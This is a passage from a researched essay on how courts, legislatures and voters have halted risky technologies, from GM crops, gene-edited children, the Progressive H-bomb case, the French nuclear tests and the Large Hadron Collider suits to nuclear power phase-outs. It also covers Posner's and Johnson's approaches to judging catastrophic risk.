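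Even after Monsanto's victory, the approval remained cancelled, so almost nobody could lawfully plant the crop, as Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court issues decision in Monsanto case* (2010) noted at the time. APHIS published its final environmental impact statement in December 2010 and approved the crop again on 27 January 2011. It had considered keeping some restrictions but chose full deregulation because it found that the alfalfa was not a plant pest and therefore fell outside its powers. Sulc, a forage specialist at Ohio State University, put the length of the review at 46 months in *Roundup Ready Alfalfa Available for Planting in 2011*. Opponents sued again and lost on appeal in 2013.

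Neither American court found that the organism before it was dangerous. NEPA lets an agency approve a project once it has completed the required study, even if the study finds risks, so an order based on a missing study lasts only until the agency completes it. Such orders can still be useful to opponents, who gained a delay of about three years in the first case and nearly four in the second. But they could not get a permanent ban this way, and they could sue only because there was a federal approval to challenge.

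### Golden rice and eggplant in the Philippines

A Philippine court has gone further, in a case over two genetically modified crops, golden rice and Bt eggplant. Golden rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its developers hope it will reduce vitamin A deficiency, which blinds up to 500,000 children a year worldwide, according to a World Health Organization figure cited in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. Bt eggplant contains a bacterial protein that kills the crop's main insect pest. Two public institutions developed the crops: the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) worked on the rice with an international partner, and the University of the Philippines Los Baños produced the eggplant. The government approved the rice for commercial growing in 2021 and the eggplant in 2022.

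Greenpeace, a farmers' network called MASIPAG and others petitioned in the Philippines for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. In *MASIPAG v. Secretary of the Department of Agriculture* (2024), the Court of Appeals revoked the permit for golden rice in April and prohibited commercial growing of golden rice and Bt eggplant until the government submitted proof of safety and of compliance with all legal requirements. The court also suspended all new applications to test, grow or import genetically modified organisms until the government improved its risk assessment and monitoring.

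One ground for the ruling was procedural, as in the American cases. The committee that assessed the golden rice field trial in Isabela province should have included a local elected official, but had none when PhilRice applied in 2017. PhilRice added one in 2019, after it had received the trial permit. The court held that this made the trial permit invalid, along with the commercial permit that depended on the trial.

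The other ground was the precautionary principle, which the judges took to mean that a lack of full scientific certainty about serious or irreversible harm counts in favour of stopping. An American judge applying *Winter* would have asked whether the plaintiffs had shown that harm was likely. The Manila court instead required the government to prove safety and did not specify how much proof would be enough. When experts conflict, it is much harder to know whether a crop has been proved safe to the judges than whether a defect in a committee's membership has been fixed, which a completed form can do.

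In August 2024 the same court withdrew its suspension of all other applications because developers and importers of other crops had not had a chance to be heard, according to BusinessWorld's *Court of Appeals narrows scope of GMO ruling after gov't motion*. The government had also warned that a ban on imports of modified corn and soya would hurt pig and poultry farmers, for whom feed makes up 60 to 70 percent of costs.

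PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the rest of the ruling. The court was still reviewing the case when Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) appeared that December, and the order against both crops remained in force. Even government projects meant to support them had stopped. Yet farmers were growing modified corn on 741,000 hectares, and the area was increasing.

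The order also did not stop PhilRice from developing other rice. In April 2026 the government approved a modified variety rich in iron and zinc for commercial growing, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). MASIPAG objected that the biosafety rules still had the faults exposed by the golden rice case (Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*). ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, has also been trying to influence judges' views on the subject. In September 2025, while PhilRice's appeal was pending, it held a workshop with the seed company Bayer where judges, academics and regulators called for a more risk-based use of the precautionary principle.

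The Philippine Supreme Court imposed an earlier halt in December 2015, when it permanently banned field trials of Bt eggplant and suspended all new applications for genetically modified organisms until the government wrote better rules. It set the decision aside seven months later because the trials had finished before any court ruled on them and new rules had replaced the old ones. The university used the trial data to apply for its later permits.

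Whether the present order does more good than harm depends on risks that the parties dispute. NAST PHL, the country's science academy, complained of an unnecessary delay to overdue innovations in *More National Scientists, Academicians and Top Scientists Signed* (2024). Greenpeace (2024) welcomed the order as, in essence, a moratorium. Food safety regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States have found golden rice safe to eat, though that does not settle every question about its effects on other plants. The order has kept Bt eggplant from Filipino farmers but has not ended its use elsewhere, and farmers in Bangladesh have grown it since 2014.

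### Gene-edited children

The ban on heritable human genome editing is broader than any of these orders and has lasted longer, but it covers only one use of a technique that is otherwise spreading fast. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so that the resulting child carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. Doctors may still use edited cells to treat an existing patient, whose children will not inherit the change. In 2023 regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle-cell disease and a related disorder, which uses blood stem cells taken from the patient, edited in a laboratory and returned to the body. In several countries scientists may also edit embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody starts a pregnancy with them.

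Heritable genome editing became an urgent question after 2012, when biologists turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. An international summit in 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to create edited children until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), a survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions. None expressly allowed such pregnancies. The United States blocks them indirectly. Since 2015 Congress has added a clause to the annual budget that forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider any application to use edited embryos, and nobody can lawfully run a clinical trial without that agency's permission.

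He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child from the experiment was born the next year. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the children ran the risks of editing for almost no medical benefit. The editing also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people against HIV, and He's own data suggested that the twins' cells did not all carry the same changes.

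Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. Chinese guidelines already forbade the experiment, but it became a specific crime only when the criminal law changed in 2021. The guidelines failed to prevent his experiment, though the punishment may have discouraged others. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have attempted a pregnancy.

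Scientists disagreed over whether to declare a formal moratorium. Eric Lander and colleagues proposed one in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019), perhaps for five years, after which each country could decide for itself under certain conditions. Berg signed it, but David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with him, thought a moratorium too rigid for such a fast-moving field. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy, including the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium. They had a commercial reason for restraint as well as an ethical one, because a scandal over edited babies could harm their members' work on treatments for existing patients.

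Investors were nevertheless funding research into heritable editing. In *Here's the latest company planning for gene-edited babies* (2025), Antonio Regalado reported in MIT Technology Review that a start-up called Preventive had raised about $30 million to study whether such editing could be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless research showed the method was safe. Two other American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, announced similar ambitions.

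### Choice, poor safety or weak demand

It is unclear how much of this restraint is a choice. Sceptics who think societies give up only technologies they did not much want can make a good case here. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have a healthy child by testing embryos and implanting an unaffected one. Editing would help mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example when both parents have the same recessive disorder. An international commission convened by the American and British science academies concluded in *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) that such couples are very rare.

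Safety is the other obstacle. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used CRISPR on human embryos that carried a mutation causing blindness, and reported in *Cell* in 2020 that the embryos failed to repair about half of the cuts. Many of the embryos lost part or all of the cut chromosome. Newer methods change single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands and should cause less damage, but nobody has shown that they are reliable enough to make a child. Given these risks, a responsible clinic would have held back even if no law existed.

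Yet fertility clinics don't always wait for strong evidence or a large market, as mitochondrial replacement shows. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, and a mother can pass on serious defects in that DNA. To avoid this, doctors move the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Few families need the procedure and its long-term effects are uncertain, but a New York doctor, John Zhang, went to Mexico to complete it for a couple whose son was born in 2016. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece then offered it for ordinary infertility, with little evidence that it helped. Britain legalised it in 2015 for serious disease, and doctors there reported the first eight births in 2025.

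Doctors tried mitochondrial replacement despite weak demand and doubtful safety, so those two factors probably don't fully explain why nobody is known to have repeated He Jiankui's experiment. Prison sentences, professional disgrace and the laws in most countries with advanced clinics plausibly account for some of the difference. The comparison is imperfect, because mitochondrial replacement moves a nucleus without cutting DNA, and British regulators had reviewed the method for years before they allowed it. Another edited child could also have been born in secret, since the child would look like any other.

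The ban will come under more pressure as the technology improves. Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 2025 that editing a handful of variants in an embryo could greatly lower the risk of common conditions such as heart disease and Alzheimer's. They assumed that scientists know which variants cause disease and can edit many at once without errors, neither of which is true yet. If both became true, nearly any parent might want to use embryo editing.

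Most official statements against heritable editing rest at least partly on safety, so a reliable method would remove one of their main arguments. Many people already accept the goal of treating disease. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72 percent of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease it would have at birth, but only 19 percent thought it appropriate to do so to make the baby more intelligent.

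## Courts asked to prevent a catastrophe

People occasionally ask courts to stop an activity that they claim could do enormous harm, although the chance is small or experts dispute it. In 1973 the International Court of Justice told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. In 1979 an American judge stopped a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. From 2008 onwards, courts in the United States and Europe refused to stop a particle collider that a few people feared would destroy the Earth. Neither of the two orders achieved its purpose, because France kept testing and other people published the bomb design.

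### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on the hydrogen bomb and asked it to check the technical details. The author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons. The department replied that parts of the article were secret by law and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine said it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day.

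The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to disclose data on the design of nuclear weapons if they have reason to believe the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It also lets the government ask for an injunction. But American courts rarely allow a prior restraint, an order that forbids someone to publish something before they have published it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

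In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against the technical parts of Morland's article. He reasoned that the Pentagon Papers were different because they described events at least three years old and no specific statute covered them. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid false starts, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since only a country with a large industry and skilled scientists could build a hydrogen bomb. He cited French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked an elementary feature of a chain reaction, a mistake that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, so he considered delay valuable even if others would eventually build one.

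Warren relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would infringe the freedom of the press, but someone could later correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", which nobody could correct. He compared the size of the two mistakes without estimating how likely the article was to lead to a nuclear war. He also thought the magazine had little to lose, since it could attack official secrecy without printing the technical details, and this helped the government.

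Both sides had filed statements from eminent scientists. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had written about the hydrogen bomb, said he did not believe that anyone outside the government's weapons programmes knew the concepts in the article. The magazine's account, *The United States vs. The Progressive*, quotes defence experts who said that the basic secret took up eleven lines and that many competent scientists could probably work it out from public documents. Warren declined to appoint his own panel of experts because he thought it would only add to the conflicting opinions. He offered the parties mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer, but they did not agree.

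In September, while the magazine was appealing, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a similar design. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

The order had delayed one magazine by about six months. As with Napster, it did not bind others who could do the same thing, and Hansen's letter suggests that the defence experts were right about how much an outsider could work out. Nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the article. That is some evidence that Warren overestimated the danger, but it cannot settle how large the risk was, because a small risk of a huge harm usually passes without the harm occurring.

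### France's nuclear tests in the Pacific

In the 1960s and early 1970s, France tested nuclear weapons in the open air over French Polynesia, and winds carried the fallout across the South Pacific. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed in 1963 to stop such tests, but France had not joined them. On 9 May 1973, Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states that accept its authority. According to the Court's overview, *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, France replied that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction and refused to take part.

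In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France) (Interim Protection)* (1973), the International Court of Justice voted 8 to 6 for an interim order against France. Until the case was decided, France was to avoid tests that deposited radioactive fallout on Australian territory. The Court made a similar order for New Zealand. France argued that the fallout was too slight to endanger anyone's health. The Court did not resolve that dispute, and thought it enough that Australia might later be able to prove irreparable damage. Under the American rule in *Winter*, Australia would have had to show that such damage was likely.

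France began a new series of tests a month later and held another in 1974. The Court could not make France obey, and France could veto any attempt by the United Nations Security Council to do so. In January 1974 France withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

In 1974, French officials, including the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that the year's atmospheric tests would be the last. The International Court of Justice treated these statements as a binding promise and considered that Australia had obtained what it wanted. In December it therefore ruled, by 9 votes to 6 in *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v France)*, that Australia's claim no longer had any object. The interim order lapsed, and the Court never decided whether the tests had been lawful.

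France kept its promise to stop atmospheric tests but continued testing underground in Polynesia until 1991. The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. Timetable of Events* records that in May 1995 France agreed to exercise "utmost restraint" over testing. A month later a new president, Jacques Chirac, announced another series. New Zealand asked the World Court to reopen its case, but the judges refused because the earlier ruling had concerned only atmospheric tests. France carried out six more underground tests and stopped for good in January 1996.

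The lawsuit was probably only part of the reason the atmospheric tests ended. Australian unions had boycotted French goods, New Zealand had sent a frigate to the test area, and France was already able to test underground. France also ignored the only direct order the Court gave it. The Court helped more by ruling that France's political announcement that it would stop was legally binding, which made it harder for a later French government to change its mind.

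### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. In 2001 theorists showed that such collisions might create microscopic black holes if space has extra dimensions. Most physicists expected any black hole to evaporate at once, but a few critics feared that one might survive, settle inside the Earth and gradually consume it.

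Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in March 2008, without a lawyer. They also feared that the collider might make a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert the rest of the planet into the same matter. They feared, too, that it might make a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that might set off another runaway reaction. American agencies had helped pay for the collider, so the plaintiffs relied on NEPA, the law that had delayed the frost-resistant bacteria. They argued that the agencies should have studied the environmental effects first.

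Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* in September 2008. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies only to "major Federal actions", and she found that the American role in CERN's collider was too small to count. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10 percent of the construction cost, and had helped build 38 of about 1,890 magnets. It had no vote at CERN. Gillmor acknowledged that the debate over the collider concerned more than just physicists, but she thought it belonged in politics and that Congress had not written NEPA to bring it into court.

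The collider had started up a little over two weeks before her ruling. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world* (2009) notes that the collider ran for only nine days before it broke down. The repairs took more than a year, causing the kind of delay that the plaintiffs had failed to get from the court.

Wagner appealed and lost in August 2010. In *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that he failed every part of the test for standing. A speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. The American government had not caused the alleged danger, because it did not control CERN. An order against the government could not remove the danger, because CERN would not have to obey it. Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so CERN was not a party. A group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, had made some of the same points to the court. According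 to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their brief, the collider would have continued even if the United States had withdrawn its money.

European plaintiffs could more easily sue the right defendant, but they also failed. Eric Johnson reports in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that a Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights refused another request in a short email that gave no reasons.

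A German woman tried to avoid CERN's immunity by suing her own government, a CERN member. She wanted it to press for collision energies no higher than those of older accelerators, and warned that the planet might otherwise have less than five years left, according to the ruling of the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010). The judges rejected her complaint because she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about" (*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). They held that she had to show at least a conceivable connection between the experiments and the disaster, however large the alleged harm. An administrative court in Münster also ruled against her in 2012 (NBC News, *German court rules that collider won't destroy Earth*).

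The German judges considered the danger itself, at least briefly, while the American and Swiss courts decided their cases on jurisdiction, standing and immunity. The scientific evidence favoured CERN. Cosmic rays strike dense stars with more energy than the collider can produce, and those stars could not have survived this long if the collisions created dangerous black holes. The collider has since run for years at close to its full design energy, and its experiments have found no microscopic black holes. Johnson is right that years without incident would not by themselves prove the collider safe, because in some disaster scenarios a black hole grows unnoticed for a long time.

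### Judge Posner's formula

A judge who cannot be sure that a harm is real could try to weigh its size against its probability. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago known for applying economics to law, proposed a way to do this in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), a dispute over a contract to distribute surgical staplers. He reasoned that a judge deciding on a preliminary injunction has incomplete evidence and may be wrong either way, so she should choose the mistake likely to cost less. She should grant the order only if

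P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm the plaintiff will suffer if the judge refuses the order, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm the defendant will suffer if the judge grants it. The judge can also count harm to other people on either side.

Suppose a factory's neighbour sues over pollution and has a 40 percent chance of winning. Without an order, the pollution will do $500,000 of irreparable harm to his land before the trial. An order would cost the factory $200,000 that it could not recover. The expected harm from wrongly refusing the order is 0.4 × $500,000, or $200,000. The expected harm from wrongly granting it is 0.6 × $200,000, or $120,000, so the judge should grant it. She does not need to know the neighbour's exact chance of winning, because she should grant the order if it is anything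 above 29 percent. She can also check the dollar amounts against land prices and the factory's accounts.

A claim about human extinction is harder to fit into the formula. P is the chance of winning the case, not the chance of the disaster, so the judge must multiply the harm by the probability that it will happen. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion. He assumed $50,000 for each of six billion lives and doubled the total to allow for future generations. Suppose that the plaintiffs have a 10 percent chance of winning and that stopping a collider would cost $2 billion. The right side is then 0.9 × $2 billion, or $1.8 billion. The left side depends on the chance of extinction:

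| Chance of extinction | Expected harm | Expected harm × P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | $120 billion | $12 billion | Grant |
| 1 in 50,000 | $12 billion | $1.2 billion | Refuse |
| 1 in 1 million | $600 million | $60 million | Refuse |

The first two probabilities come from a real safety review of an earlier collider on Long Island. Johnson recounts that four physicists calculated, under one set of assumptions, that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, and called this limit comfortable. After Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, criticised their reasoning, they revised the limit to 1 in 50,000. Both figures were upper limits rather than estimates, and nobody could check them against past disasters. Yet in this example the revision would reverse the court's decision.

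The value of the harm is just as uncertain. Johnson replaced Posner's $50,000 per life with $5 million, a figure economists have derived from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs, and got $30 quadrillion for the people alive today. When he counted every year of human life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, he got nearly $4 septillion, a 4 followed by 24 zeros. At that value, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would justify stopping the collider. If the loss is infinite, any chance above zero would justify it. Johnson notes that the phrase "no risk of any significance", which CERN's defenders used, could mean either no chance at all or a very small one.

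Posner had also used such figures to argue that the Long Island collider would make a net loss of $100 million. He admitted that his estimate of its research benefits, $250 million a year, was arbitrary. Johnson changed that estimate to $350 million, lowered the value of a life to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

Posner did not offer the formula as a new legal standard, and he warned that judges usually cannot put numbers on the harms. Federal courts can now reject such claims more simply, because *Winter* requires irreparable harm to be likely. A plaintiff who proved a 1-in-5,000 chance of extinction would still lose. This rule spares judges from deciding cases on invented numbers, but it also makes them disregard small risks that nearly everyone would want someone to take seriously.

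### Johnson's proposals for judging the scientists

Johnson, then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, wanted courts to hear such cases instead of finding procedural reasons to avoid them. His main precedent was a 1946 dispute between a railway and a Kentucky coal company that wanted to remove the pillars of coal supporting a mountainside above the tracks. The trial judge refused an injunction because a landslide would hit a passing train only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed the decision and said that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds" (Johnson).

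That case supports the collider's opponents less than the quotation suggests. The trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip, and everyone knew what a landslide could do to a train. In the collider case, the experts disputed whether the dangerous object could exist.

A judge has little hope of settling that dispute alone. Johnson doubted that even a well-educated physicist from another field could follow CERN's main safety paper. A court may also hold its first hearing just ten days after the suit begins. He thought expert witnesses would not help much either, because they would all fear for their careers or their lives. He therefore proposed that judges examine how the scientists had reached their conclusion, and suggested four ways to do so.

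Johnson thought a judge should trust a safety argument less if the theory behind it is new or changing quickly. In 1999 physicists said that accelerators would be too weak to make black holes for the foreseeable future, but theorists contradicted this two years later. CERN's safety argument in 2003 relied on black holes evaporating, and the next year a pioneer of the theory questioned whether they would. CERN's scientists introduced the argument from dense stars only in 2008, a few months before the collider's planned start.

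A judge should also allow for ordinary mistakes in the work. Johnson borrowed this idea from the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who observed that an expert's probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the event that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

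Suppose experts put the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, suppose the risk is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' figure. Serious flaws do occur in important work. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield five megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout killed a member of a Japanese fishing crew that was outside the closed area.

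A court could also look for honest errors of judgment, such as groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. The investigators of the Columbia space shuttle disaster blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that damaged the shuttle. Johnson suspected that CERN was vulnerable to the same problem. One of its physicists had called the collider's critics "nuts" in a talk to colleagues. Lawyers could question staff under oath to find out whether anyone had kept quiet about a concern.

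Finally, the judge should ask who stood to gain. Johnson wrote that all five members of CERN's safety panel worked for the laboratory. The panel relied on a paper by two scientists, one a CERN employee and the other about to start a visiting position there. He thought it would be a scandal if a drug company tried to sell a medicine on that basis. He accepted that physicists would not knowingly destroy the world, but argued that they might tolerate more risk than other people would for the sake of their experiments.

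Johnson would let a judge grant an injunction based on any one of these inquiries. He took no position on whether a court should stop the collider, and he thought the odds of disaster were very slight. He objected that nobody independent of CERN had tested its assurances.

### Objections to Johnson's approach

A judge who counts scientists' past errors against them could halt any experiment, because scientists have been wrong about many things. Johnson recognised this danger, and also that people with frivolous objections could exploit a court's inability to follow difficult science. He said judges should therefore look for specific signs, such as recent changes in the theory. But most ambitious research uses new theory and employs many of the people who understand it best, so these signs would often appear in safe projects too.

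Physicists could also reasonably ask a critic to identify their mistake rather than assume there is one. Johnson conceded that this is fair in a scientific debate, but argued that it is not fair when the scientists want to act on their conclusion and other people bear the risk. His point is a good reason to check their work more carefully but a weaker reason to stop them, because a biased scientist can still be right, and discounting CERN's argument does not give a judge evidence of danger.

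Johnson's inquiries may help a judge estimate how likely the safety argument is to be flawed, but the Ord formula also requires the chance of disaster if it is flawed. In the example above, that chance was one in ten thousand, a figure with no evidence behind it. If it were one in ten billion, the experts' possible mistakes would hardly matter. The judge therefore still needs the same kind of unsupported number that Posner's formula requires.

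Johnson's approach is also hard to use in an emergency, because sworn questioning and searches of internal documents take months, while a plaintiff who wants to prevent an imminent catastrophe needs an order at once. It would work better at a full trial, or in a case where much of the evidence is already public. Johnson expected judges to face similar claims about artificial intelligence, and some AI executives have publicly warned of catastrophe, which CERN's managers never did.

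Some remedies Johnson cites do not need a court. Kent proposed that people with no stake in an experiment should help settle the acceptable risk well in advance. Another physicist, Francesco Calogero, suggested appointing one team to assess the danger objectively and a second to argue that the experiment is unsafe. A government could require both before it pays for a machine, when changing the plans is still cheap. Wagner and Sancho sued less than six months before the collider started, after CERN had spent billions of dollars building it.

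## Nuclear power phase-outs

Utilities began building nuclear power stations in the 1950s, and opponents have since tried most legal means of stopping them. An American court ordered a review that held up licences, California refused to approve new plants, Austrian voters kept a finished plant from opening, and Germany closed all its reactors. By late 2026, however, Belgium had repealed its phase-out and Italy had passed a law to prepare for new reactors. American companies were preparing to reopen closed reactors, partly to supply data centres.

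### The licensing pause after Calvert Cliffs

In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed the plants. NEPA, the environmental review law that later delayed the frost-resistant bacteria, took effect that January, and the AEC interpreted its new duties narrowly. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors today, the AEC did so because its staff could barely keep up with applications and feared that full reviews would cause long delays.

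Opponents of a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged the AEC's rules. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit found four faults in them:

- The AEC's hearing boards ignored environmental damage unless somebody raised it.
- Nobody could raise damage other than radiation at hearings announced before March 1971, 14 months after the law took effect.
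- The AEC accepted other agencies' certificates, for example on water pollution, instead of weighing the damage against the plant's benefits itself.
- If a plant was already under construction, the AEC would not consider changing the design until the builders had finished.

The judges said that the AEC's reading of the hearing requirement "makes a mockery of the Act". They worried that changes to a finished plant would cost so much that the AEC would probably accept the damage. They therefore urged the agency to consider temporary halts in construction, but did not order any. In *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1972), the same court refused to stop work on another plant during its review, calling the request premature.

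The AEC decided not to appeal the July 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* ruling. Davis (2019) reports in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* that the agency had 65 applications waiting at the start of 1972, covering 97 reactors. He attributes a 17-month halt in major licensing, which ended in May 1972, to the case. But the halt must have begun around December 1970, so the ruling can explain only about the last ten months. The AEC itself called the new reviews "a principal factor". It was also dealing with disturbing experiments on a small model reactor, in which about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water escaped without reaching the core.

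The reviews soon became quicker. The industry had expected them to add two years to each project, but by 1973 the average review for a construction permit took less than ten months. The Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975 and is still running. At the end of 1973 the country had 199 reactors in operation, under construction or under contract, so the pause had not deterred utilities.

The AEC's reputation suffered more lasting damage. The NRC history describes how the AEC tried to keep the cooling experiments from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Critics concluded that an agency that promoted reactors could not be trusted to judge their safety, and in 1974 Congress split the AEC in two.

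### California's condition on new plants

In June 1976 Californians rejected Proposition 15, an initiative to restrict nuclear power on safety grounds, by about two to one. The legislature had already passed a milder alternative. It barred the state from approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose permanently of spent fuel, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. Rhode Island had restricted new plants two years earlier and other states followed, mainly because the country had nowhere to put the waste, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

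Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law pre-empted California's moratorium. The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Congress had given the federal government sole control over nuclear safety, but left the states to decide whether they needed a new power station and what kind. A moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would therefore have been invalid. California said its concern was economic, because a plant with no room left for spent fuel might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for it. The Court accepted this explanation and declined to look for the legislators' real motives.

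A state that feared radiation could therefore stop new reactors as long as its law's purpose was economic. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, agreed with the result but complained that the Court had given little useful guidance on when federal law displaces state law.

The condition has worked as a ban because the United States still has no permanent disposal site fifty years later. The trial court found that the two utilities would revive their plans for new plants if they won, which suggests that the law had blocked some projects. But utilities in states with no moratorium also stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, so California would probably have built few more without the law. The law did not apply to reactors already under construction, and two of those, at Diablo Canyon, still operate. In 2022 the legislature voted to keep them open until 2030, five years longer than planned.

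### The Austrian plant that never opened

Austria began building its first nuclear plant in 1971, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and spent several billion schillings on it, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, by the history museum hdgö. As protests grew, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, called a referendum. On 5 November 1978, voters rejected the plant by 50.5 percent to 49.5, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against him rather than the plant. He stayed in office and won a larger majority in the next year's election.

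Parliament banned nuclear power that December. The plant's owners hoped the ban would be reversed and kept the plant in working order until 1985, when they decided to sell the fuel and parts. By then the plant had cost about €1 billion in today's currency. Politicians kept arguing about nuclear power until 1986, when a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded and spread fallout over much of Europe. Opposition then became a settled national position, and the ban has been part of the constitution since 1999.

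A tiny majority stopped a finished plant for good, but a later accident was a major reason the decision lasted. Austrians could also get electricity from plentiful hydropower, additional imports, and a station that burned coal until 2019, which they built a few kilometres from Zwentendorf.

### Germany's exit

Germany's decision took longer and changed direction twice. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power, and a 2002 law put the agreement into effect. The law banned new nuclear plants and capped the electricity each existing plant could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. A company could transfer part of an old reactor's allowance to a newer one. At the expected rate of production, the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s.

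Angela Merkel's centre-right government kept the ban on new plants but in late 2010 extended the lives of the existing ones by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within days Merkel ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors to shut for three months. Later that month the Greens won the year's most important state election, in Baden-Württemberg. In June parliament voted 513 to 79 to cancel the extension. The seven reactors never reopened, nor did an eighth that was already out of service. The law gave each of the remaining nine a closing date, the last at the end of 2022.

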